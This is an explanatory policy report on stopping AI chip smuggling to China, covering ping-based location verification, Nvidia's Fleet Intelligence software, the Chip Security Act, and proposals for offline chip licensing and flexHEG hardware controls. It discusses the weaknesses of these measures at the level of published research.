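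Nobody knows how many chips have reached China this way. The more than ten schemes exposed by prosecutors and journalists give only a minimum. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024. That figure comes from a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which gave a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

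These estimates depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose investigators know of 50,000 smuggled chips, an invented figure. The total is 100,000 if they have missed half of it and 500,000 if they have missed 90%.

Trade records offer a separate check on where chips go. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. At $30,000 per GPU, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 107,000 GPUs, or fewer if it also covered the other server parts. Customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third country, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

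### Why not use GPS?

Satellite positioning is less reliable for tracking smuggled chips than for tracking deliveries. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* compares the two, arguing that a country able to "track pizzas and Ubers" can track its most valuable technology. A delivery driver's phone works out its own position from satellite signals and reports it, and the driver has no reason to interfere, whereas a smuggler does. Faking GPS signals costs about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The real signals also often fail to get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out.

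IAPS compares three ways to locate a chip:

| Method | How it works | Precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | The chip calculates its own position | 3–100 m | Cheap to fake and unreliable indoors |
| Nearby networks | The chip reports the phone masts or Wi-Fi routers around it | 50–500 m | Relies on insecure networks and usually needs an antenna |
| Signal delay | Servers time the chip's replies | 10–1,000 km | Needs many servers in well-chosen places |

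IAPS prefers signal delay because it is the hardest method to fake, although it is also the least precise. Export enforcement needs less precision than most uses, since officials who can show that a chip is not in China don't have to know which building it is in.

### Calculating the distance

In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs the nonce with its attestation key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. If T is the total time, p is the shortest time in which the chip could produce its signature, and v is the speed of the signal, the chip's distance d is at most

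d ≤ v × (T − p) / 2.

Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the possible distance.

Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur and that it needs at least 2 milliseconds to sign. A landmark in Singapore gets the reply after 12 milliseconds, and one in Bangkok after 20. The chip is then within 200 × (12 − 2) / 2 = 1,000 km of Singapore and within 200 × (20 − 2) / 2 = 1,800 km of Bangkok. The table applies both limits to four cities, using approximate distances.

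| City | Distance from Singapore (limit 1,000 km) | Distance from Bangkok (limit 1,800 km) | Could the chip be there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 300 km | 1,200 km | Yes |
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 1,400 km | Yes |
| Jakarta, Indonesia | 900 km | 2,300 km | No |
| Sanya, southern China | 2,000 km | 1,100 km | No |

Singapore's reply alone would not have ruled out Jakarta, and Bangkok's alone would not have ruled out Sanya. The two replies together rule out both cities, but they can't be used to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Johor Bahru.

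A chip in Sanya would need at least 22 milliseconds to answer a signal from Singapore. Its owner could delay the reply further but not make it arrive sooner. Erich Grunewald, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, therefore describes the method as a way to rule out a chip being further away than its intended buyer.

A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is. If congestion delayed the reply to Singapore to 42 milliseconds, the test could only place the chip within 4,000 km, a range that includes Shanghai. The chip could still be in Kuala Lumpur, and its owner would have done nothing wrong. A regulator has to decide whether to test again, send an inspector or treat the result as a violation.

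The distance limit also depends on the value chosen for v. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would widen the Singapore limit to 1,500 km in case the owner had built a radio link, which would still exclude Sanya. Ordinary internet traffic is much slower than either figure because it takes indirect routes and waits in queues. IAPS warns that if a verifier narrowed the limit by assuming typical speeds, an owner could exploit this with dark fibre, which is private cable that avoids the congestion. If the verifier assumed 100 km per millisecond, it would place the chip within 500 km of Singapore, but an owner with a direct private line could answer just as quickly from 1,000 km away.

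Locating chips near a border requires landmarks close by. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city within 1.4 milliseconds, plus signing time, to show that it was not across the border. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That accuracy requires an unexplained delay of less than about a third of a millisecond.

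### A key in one country and a chip in another

The landmark measures its distance from whichever device holds the attestation key. If an owner extracted the key, as researchers have done from an Intel server processor, a small computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign every reply while the GPU ran in China.

Timing the reply makes relaying much less useful to a smuggler. A decoy in Kuala Lumpur could pass each nonce to a GPU in China, but the GPU's reply would arrive too late. Timing could not stop Parno's cuckoo attack on PCs because their security modules signed too slowly and irregularly. For timing to work on a GPU, the GPU would have to sign quickly and consistently.

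A GPU fingerprint would not depend on a key, but if the running time of Tee and Happel's function varied by 1%, the GPU could be about 2,900 km farther away without the test detecting it. The Singapore limit in the example would then grow from 1,000 to 3,900 km, which would no longer exclude much of China. Matching CSET's best accuracy would require the running time to stay constant to about 0.01%. A verifier could instead time a short signature and check the fingerprint separately, but then a decoy with a stolen key could sign the timed request while the real GPU supplied the fingerprint from elsewhere.

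A chip can also fail to answer. Avellar and Grunewald note that timing reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a smuggler would probably divert them. Once a chip should be in use, silence is suspicious, although some silent GPUs will have broken down. An inspector could ask to see the silent ones.

Even when a chip's location is correctly identified, a large gap remains in the export rules, because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet. Voltgrid News lists this among the limitations CSET identified. The Commerce Department has dealt with it separately, with new rules on remote access.

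### What CSET found

In September 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which judges location methods by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They considered physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and signal timing. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could stage a video inspection or generate the footage with AI.

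To compare costs, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect in each. Inspections never detected more chips per dollar than signal timing. With so many scenarios, the result is unlikely to depend on one lucky choice of figures, but a simulation cannot show how real smugglers would respond. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that no one can know exactly how much.

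Timing costs less per chip as the fleet grows, because the landmarks are mostly a fixed cost. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose timing costs $1 million a year plus $1 per chip, and inspection costs $200 per chip.

| Chips | Timing every chip | Inspecting every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1.01 million | $2 million |
| 100,000 | $1.1 million | $20 million |
| 1,000,000 | $2 million | $200 million |

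Inspectors would normally examine only a sample, which narrows the difference but also catches fewer diverted chips. Inspectors can find things that timing misses, such as a decoy computer where a GPU should be. CSET therefore recommends using timing to find leads and inspections to follow them up.

CSET is less optimistic than IAPS was two years earlier. IAPS thought a software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and argues that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Both think the method could help investigators but don't expect it to stop smuggling by itself.

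CSET also recommends making one body responsible for keeping a record of where every chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, or it could be the chip designers or trusted third parties. Without this record, someone who correctly locates a chip in Johor Bahru can't tell whether it should be there. A certified third party would run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest like the one in New Jersey, where the people who held the voting machines also inspected their seals.

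### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as an optional maintenance service. When Nvidia presented it in December 2025, data-centre operators could use it to monitor power consumption and find overheating equipment and failing parts. Nvidia also said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors.

By May 2026 the service was generally available. A small program on each server, called an agent, continuously sends data about the GPUs to Nvidia's cloud service, according to a post by Nvidia. The service also performs remote attestation, with Nvidia as the verifier, to show that each GPU is genuine and running approved firmware. Voltgrid News reports that this works only on Blackwell GPUs and the newer Vera Rubin generation, which leaves out the older H100 and H200.

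On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and said that it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The announcement gives no start date, no list of models, no penalty for companies that refuse, and no details of how or how often the tool determines a GPU's location.

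Attestation alone does not show where a GPU is, so the method used to locate it matters. A signed report proves which GPU is answering, but the GPU would sign the same report in Shanghai. An owner could disguise a location based on the server's internet address by routing the connection through another country. A timed reply would be much harder to fake.

The owner also controls the server on which the agent runs and can remove the program. Nvidia would notice that the agent had stopped reporting, but to enforce compliance it would need something to withhold, such as further sales or technical support. That threat would give a neocloud that wants to buy the next generation of chips a strong reason to comply, but it would hardly deter a shell company that makes one large purchase and disappears.

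The figure of 100,000 GPUs is less than a quarter of the 450,000 that smugglers may have moved in two years. Customers who chose the software while it was optional probably had the least to hide. Making it compulsory should reach less willing companies, but the rule covers only neoclouds, and some of the routes Kondi identified run through universities and trading companies. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that products are still where they should be.

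### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. The bill would require exporters to protect advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" that helps reveal illegal diversion. It allows several kinds of mechanism, though news reports often call the requirement chip tracking. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal declarations by companies and location trackers as possibilities. A legal declaration comes from a person, so it involves no signed report from the chip.

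In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the committee's text requires only one mechanism and lets the Commerce Department decide which. If the department chose audits, the text would require only "periodic" ones. Rehman wants random or short-notice visits instead, as in nuclear inspections.

The revised bill also gives the government more time than the original did:

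| Step | Version of May 2025 | Committee version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within 1 year |
| Require companies to report diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

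If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the basic requirement could start as late as December 2027 and the stronger one as late as December 2030. Rehman suspects that industry pressure led to the longer first deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025, already extends that deadline from 180 days to a year, well before the chip industry's public objections of March 2026. Earlier lobbying could still explain the change.

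The reporting rule would sensibly require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time for repairs. They would also have to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake a location. The bill would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, although CSET considers such central knowledge important.

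Under the bill, a chip in the wrong country would keep working. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill's wording rules out any requirement for kill switches or geographic locks, and that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Investigators and courts would have to punish violations, and they can reach a distributor in Singapore more easily than a data centre in China.

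The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten more employees to carry out the bill, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Ten may be too few for a large tracking system. If a million chips each reported once a week and 0.1% of the checks failed for innocent reasons, companies would have 1,000 failures a week to explain. If they passed a tenth of these on to BIS, it would receive 100 reports a week, and the ten employees would also be writing rules and processing licences. The Budget Office expects very few additional people and companies to face penalties.

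By December 2026 the bill's supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is the official text, dated 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the defence bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, identifies the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills in the package. Negotiators softened another, on chipmaking equipment, before including it, so the chip-tracking deadlines may also differ from those in the committee's version.

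Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, says the defence bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. A ban would probably raise the price that Chinese buyers will pay for a smuggled chip, so smugglers could afford to spend more on defeating a location check.

### Objections from industry and from China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had responded to technical questions in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays MIT Technology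 Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so the account is not neutral, but Nvidia's decision to require its own location tool less than three weeks later makes it more believable. The association's objection could still be partly right. Getting a cooperative customer's GPU to answer a timed message is an ordinary engineering task, but it is much harder to make the answer trustworthy when the customer is a smuggler with a laboratory. Nobody has yet tested a large system against such an opponent.

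The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a way into the systems that use the chips. Any program that accepts messages from outside adds some risk. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the feature is unlike the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A timed reply needs to contain only a signature, and the landmark doesn't need to see the chip's data. The risk would grow if a later law let regulators use the same connection to shut a chip down, because a flaw could then let an attacker do the same.

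China's government has treated tracking proposals as a security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, tracking could also expose where European and Asian research institutions keep their servers and the condition of their chips.

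A back door would let an outsider control the chip or read its data, and neither signal timing nor the Chip Security Act requires one. The Fudan commentary's separate concern about exposure is harder to dismiss, because the system is meant to reveal a chip's location to someone other than its owner. Fleet Intelligence also collects much more than location, including how heavily the owner uses each GPU.

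## AI accelerators with built-in rules: licences and flexHEG

The Chip Security Act would help regulators find a smuggled chip, but the chip would keep working. Two other proposals would make the hardware itself block unauthorised use. Offline licensing would give each chip a limited amount of use that only a regulator could renew. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would put a small supervising processor beside each AI chip and seal the two together, so that governments could agree on rules for what the chip may do and change them later. Both proposals are still largely designs and estimates, so older devices are a useful guide to how they might fail.

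### A licence for a fixed number of cycles

Offline licensing came from two think tank reports published in January 2024, one by RAND and one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024). That April, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) detailed a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update.

The licence is a small file that identifies one chip, includes a licence number and specifies how many clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one beat of the signal that paces a processor. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, and the manufacturer's signature on the firmware prevents the owner from replacing that key.

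When the chip starts, it looks for a licence and checks that it names this chip, has a higher number than any the chip has used, grants a reasonable allowance and carries a valid signature. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the number, adds the allowance to a meter and begins work. The meter counts down with each cycle, and at zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. The owner can deliver the licence by any route, so the scheme also works in a data centre with no internet connection.

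Petrie counts cycles because the aim is only to switch the chip on or off, so the chip doesn't have to recognise what it is computing. Recognising the computation was the hard part of Nvidia's mining limit.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At an assumed rate of 1.5 billion cycles a second, it would last

10¹⁵ / (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds, or 7.7 days.

| Cycles per licence | Running time | Licences needed for five years |
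|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 7.7 days | 237 |
| 4 × 10¹⁵ | 31 days | 60 |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 93 days | 20 |

A short licence limits how long a stolen chip keeps working, but the chip has to record every licence it has used. If the record is in ordinary flash memory, the owner can restore an earlier copy and use the same licence again. Petrie proposes burning a fuse for each licence instead. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits, and 100 bits would last about two years with 7.7-day licences. They would run out sooner if the owner often switched the chip off, because it would lose any unused allowance each time.

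A chip with no safe memory could generate a nonce at each start and accept only a licence signed for that nonce, but the owner would then need the regulator's approval after every restart.

The manufacturer also has to block older firmware, which has no licence check. Fuses can do this, as on the Xbox 360, but if the chip has already been sold, its owner has to install the update first. The regulator would therefore want an attestation that the chip has raised its minimum firmware version. Before issuing more licences, it could also ask for proof that the owner has used the earlier ones, because an owner with a stockpile could keep using the chip after the regulator stopped approving use.

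Petrie estimated that a firmware lock would take three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version and a year for deployment. Nvidia's public documents suggest that its H100 already has most of the necessary features. But the lock depends on a start-up check, which fault injection can defeat, as it did on the Xbox 360 and Xbox One. Attackers would also gain far more from unlocking a $30,000 GPU than from unlocking a console.

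### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing the single check with thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but necessary operation, such as sending data left or right. The block starts with no allowance, generates a nonce, and enables its operation only when it receives a licence signed for that nonce. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

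To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie considers a secret project to unlock more than 10,000 chips with $1 billion, or at most $100,000 per chip. The extra blocks raise c, the cost per device in the break-even rule for attackers.

The blocks don't protect against a mistake they all share. If the signature check has a logical flaw, one method may unlock every block on every chip. The manufacturer also fixes the regulator's public key in the wiring, so it can't replace that key if someone steals the matching private key. Petrie therefore suggests giving different batches different keys and mixing several kinds of block on each chip.

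The main design uses ECDSA signatures, but fixing any one scheme in silicon for the life of a chip looks unwise after the AI companies' warning about weaknesses in cryptography. Petrie proposed adding some blocks that use post-quantum signatures and some that use no cryptography. The blocks without cryptography would hold 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to supply 50 of them, chosen at random. Petrie estimates that after five years of monthly licences, someone who had recorded them all would still need about a year to guess the next one.

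### A supervisor on the data path

A licence covers everything a chip does, whereas flexHEG is meant to allow some work and refuse the rest. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea from a concept of David Dalrymple's. A three-part study commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, followed in 2025.

The supervising chip, called the guarantee processor, would have a published design. In the version that Petrie and Aarne recommend, it sits on the data path, so all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through it. It can encrypt results so that only approved chips can read them, and it can cut the AI chip off. The makers of the guarantee processor don't have to trust the AI chip's internal design, which its manufacturer may refuse to publish.

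The guarantee processor is too small to repeat all of the AI chip's work. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to recheck roughly what one of the 192 processing units in an Nvidia Blackwell GPU does. If it chooses operations at random and the owner has misreported k of them, its chance of catching at least one is

1 − (191/192)ᵏ.

The chance of detection reaches 95% at 574 false reports. An owner would almost certainly be caught disguising an entire training run, but could probably hide a few operations.

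One possible rule limits the total computation that goes into an AI model. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept a single running total, B would send back a total of 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 to it, counting them twice. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip. The counts are then 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 MB.

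An owner could get round the limit by saving a partly trained model and feeding it into a new run disguised as training data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could require an auditor's approval for outside data or delay its use. If each run may use 10²⁶ operations and outside data must wait three months, reaching 10²⁷ operations takes ten runs, and the nine waits between them add up to at least 27 months.

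Rules that only require counting operations are among the easier ones to enforce. But Petrie, Aarne and colleagues concede in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that a chip can't tell whether someone looking for flaws in a computer system means to fix or exploit them.

### Changing the rules and destroying the chip

Nobody knows which rules AI will need in five years, so the guarantee processor accepts updates. It installs an update only if enough of the approved parties have signed it, for example five out of seven governments. Each version of the rules expires, perhaps after three months, and the chip then stops until its owner installs a newer one. Without an expiry date, owners could avoid a stricter rule by not installing the update.

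The enclosure would erase the private keys when its sensors detected an intrusion, as the IBM 4758's enclosure did. To enforce a rule on future use, it would also have to disable the chip.

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable a chip. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it, which would also work on existing hardware. A new chip could contain thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. The chip would not run once they had closed. The most experimental option is nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy parts of the chip.

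### From firmware to new silicon

A manufacturer could introduce these protections in stages. The time estimates below come from Petrie and Aarne, except the one for firmware, which comes from Petrie (2024).

| Stage | What it adds | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a TEE | Signed records of the work done | Near term | The owner can run other software or attack the TEE |
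| New firmware | A halt without a licence | About a year | Fault injection at start-up |
| Added hardware, such as a new network card | Control over traffic between servers | 2–4 years if it fits easily | The owner may separate it from the AI chip |
| New silicon | Rules and checks inside the AI chip | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier work | Needs the manufacturer's help; harder to audit |

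The last estimate is one to four years to redesign the leading chips, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to fall behind. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, the process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large data centres by 2027, but on this timeline only the weaker stages could be ready by then.

They favour starting with the network card because companies other than Nvidia can make one. They estimate that a serious development effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for its separate projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years. That is a small sum compared with what AI data centres cost. Cooperation is harder to get than money, since a data-centre operator would have to replace network equipment that it has built its own systems around.

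By August 2024 a team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. Petrie and colleagues did not intend this version to meet their security requirements. By 2025 there was also a prototype that measured a chip's power use. Neither is evidence that an enclosure can withstand an attacker. The 2025 plan includes red-team testing, in which specialists try to break both the enclosure and the guarantee processor.

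### Chips already sold

Licences and flexHEG don't restrict a chip that its owner never updates. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Neither incentive would have much effect on a smuggler.

Chips made without the restrictions do become a smaller share of total computing power over time. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold each year. The table is based on the assumptions that every new chip has the restrictions from some date on and that owners never retire the old ones.

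| Years after that date | Unrestricted share if the total grows 2.3-fold a year | If it grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 67% |
| 2 | 19% | 44% |
| 4 | 4% | 20% |

But the old chips don't get weaker, and better algorithms let them train more capable models. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reply that whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead and can use the lead to prepare defences. That is a reasonable answer for a government worried about the most advanced models, but it is much less reassuring if a model of fixed ability, such as one that can help design a biological weapon, is already dangerous. They would also count the existing chips, register them and recall some to add the new hardware.

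### One flaw in every chip

A flaw in the guarantee processor's firmware would affect every chip that runs that firmware. An update can repair the flaw, but a chip with a three-month deadline could keep running the old version for most of that time. The update itself could also take longer than the 19 days Nintendo took to repair the Switch 2, because several governments might have to sign it.

Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which one country secretly finds a flaw that lets it bypass the rules on its own chips. If every update needs that country's signature, it can refuse to sign the fix and leave its rivals bound by the rules. They think this possibility alone could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states.

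The Switch 2 jailbreak made with Codex suggests that AI may make such discoveries more common, but the attack never reached the boot ROM, so it is weak evidence about a small processor built for security. Defenders can also use AI to search for flaws before release, and Petrie and colleagues expect it to help write and check the verification software. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, and can keep looking for years after the chip leaves the factory.

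### Attackers who can see inside

Imaging a chip does little harm to the licensing scheme because the chip holds only a public key, so an attacker would have to change the circuits. Petrie argues that the features on modern AI chips are too small for the most common editing tools and that thousands of precise edits per chip would be impractical.

FlexHEG devices need private keys to sign their reports, so they depend on the enclosure to erase the keys before an attacker reaches them. Petrie and Aarne think nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, at an unknown cost per device. The damage depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. One opened device may be enough to steal an AI model, while an unauthorised training run could require thousands.

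The same attackers may also help to design or manufacture the protections. Aarne and Petrie suggest having an international body take images of a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and compare them with the published design. If a factory had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of sampling at least one of them would be 63%. If it had altered 100, the chance would be 10%. The examiners would also have to recognise the alteration.

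### Outages and signing keys

An honest owner loses the use of a chip if licence renewals stop arriving. Suppose renewal dates are spread evenly, nobody holds a spare licence, and the licensing service fails for three days. About 39% of chips on 7.7-day licences would stop, compared with 10% of chips on 31-day licences. Spare licences would prevent this, but they would also let owners run their chips for longer after the regulator cut off their renewals. Petrie recommends delivering licences by satellite or on storage devices in an emergency.

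Losing the signing keys altogether would be far worse, because every chip would eventually stop working permanently. A thief who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. Backups in several places guard against loss but give thieves more targets. Petrie therefore wants several independent parties to sign each licence, so that a thief would need more than one key.

Shared control creates political problems. If every government must approve each update, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by withholding approval until the current rules expire. Aarne and Petrie propose requiring unanimity for new rules but only a majority to extend the old ones. With three blocs, two could still force concessions from the third. A group could also publicly agree to a stricter update while secretly signing an extension of the looser rules for its own data centres, where the chips could not detect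 that a newer version existed.

One safeguard is a permanent baseline that allows small groups of chips to run. It would protect ordinary users from censorship or a failed negotiation, but nobody could fix a flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia argued against such controls in August 2025, soon after China's internet regulator questioned it about alleged back doors. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch is a permanent flaw and a single point of failure that attackers would try to exploit. The company notes that its GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia does accept monitoring and remote-wipe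 software that the customer chooses and controls.

This is a good argument against a secret command that could stop any GPU at once, but offline licensing has no such command. A chip stops when its allowance runs out without a renewal, so an attacker would have to block renewals until the allowances ran out, which would give operators time to respond. But the owner's complaint about control still applies, since a regulator can stop a hospital's GPU by not renewing its licence.

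Proponents of flexHEG also answer that outsiders could inspect the open design for back doors and that no single government could change the rules. Petrie and colleagues separate the guarantee processor from the circuit that destroys the chip, so that no remote message can trigger that circuit. These measures would remove much of the secrecy and the single point of control that Nvidia objects to. They would not prevent false alarms, and an update signed by enough governments could still halt every chip.

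CNAS (2024) had already distinguished good designs from bad ones in a December paper, citing the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops as a reliable control that protects customers' privacy. The Secure Enclave restricts which operating systems a device will run, but it largely serves owners by making their phones less attractive to thieves. A licence, by contrast, restricts an owner who may have strong reasons to break it.

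Nvidia's own record on such controls is mixed. Its mining limit restricted what customers could do with cards they had bought, although it could not switch a card off. In September 2026 the company presented Sentry, which can quarantine AI agents within milliseconds, according to Lacsina's *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*. For export enforcement it has preferred tracking software and staff, and on 1 December it announced three senior compliance and security posts that report to its chief executive.

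### Checking from outside the chip

Some of the same goals don't require controls inside the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which grew out of an August 2024 workshop, distinguishes mechanisms that show outsiders how a developer is training AI from those that enforce a rule. Outsiders can get much of the information about training from audits, network equipment and inspections.

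In one kind of audit, the developer's hardware records hashes of its memory at random moments. The developer later hands over the full memory snapshots, along with the code and data that show how each one led to the next. The auditor can rerun parts of the work to check. Petrie and Aarne consider this relatively simple to build, but the audit exposes trade secrets and takes skilled engineers a long time.

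A network tap copies the traffic on a cable between servers. Inspectors can supply their own tap, and the GPU keeps working if the tap fails. A fast network card handles 100 GB a second, or about 8,600 TB a day, which is impractical to store, so a tap would have to keep hashes or a random sample. It would also miss traffic that stays inside a server rack, where some systems connect 72 GPUs. If the owner encrypts the traffic, inspectors can see only how much data is moving.

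Large training runs exchange data between machines constantly, so inspectors could slow them severely by allowing only slow cables between small groups of GPUs. For example, the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending them takes about 8 seconds at 100 gigabytes a second, but 1.8 hours at 1 gigabit a second. Inspectors could check the cables without trusting the GPUs, though new training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit.

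Physical inspections can also be introduced sooner than new chips. Avellar and Grunewald chose their checks on exported chips because governments could introduce them in about a year. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions of FlexHEG would need occasional inspections too, and therefore a register of owners and locations. Dalrymple had originally hoped for a device so secure that no authority would have to know where it was, but they concluded that nobody could justifiably trust a new technology to be that secure.

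Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification might also be more stable than one based on enforced rules. If countries discovered that another had broken the agreement, they could respond immediately, without first having to remove the rules from their own chips. Verification is harder when chips disappear. A government could report 10,000 GPUs lost in transit while running them in a secret data centre, and neither a tap nor an inspector could check chips that nobody can find. If those chips needed licences, the other countries could refuse to renew them, and the GPUs would stop working wherever they were unless their holder had broken the lock.
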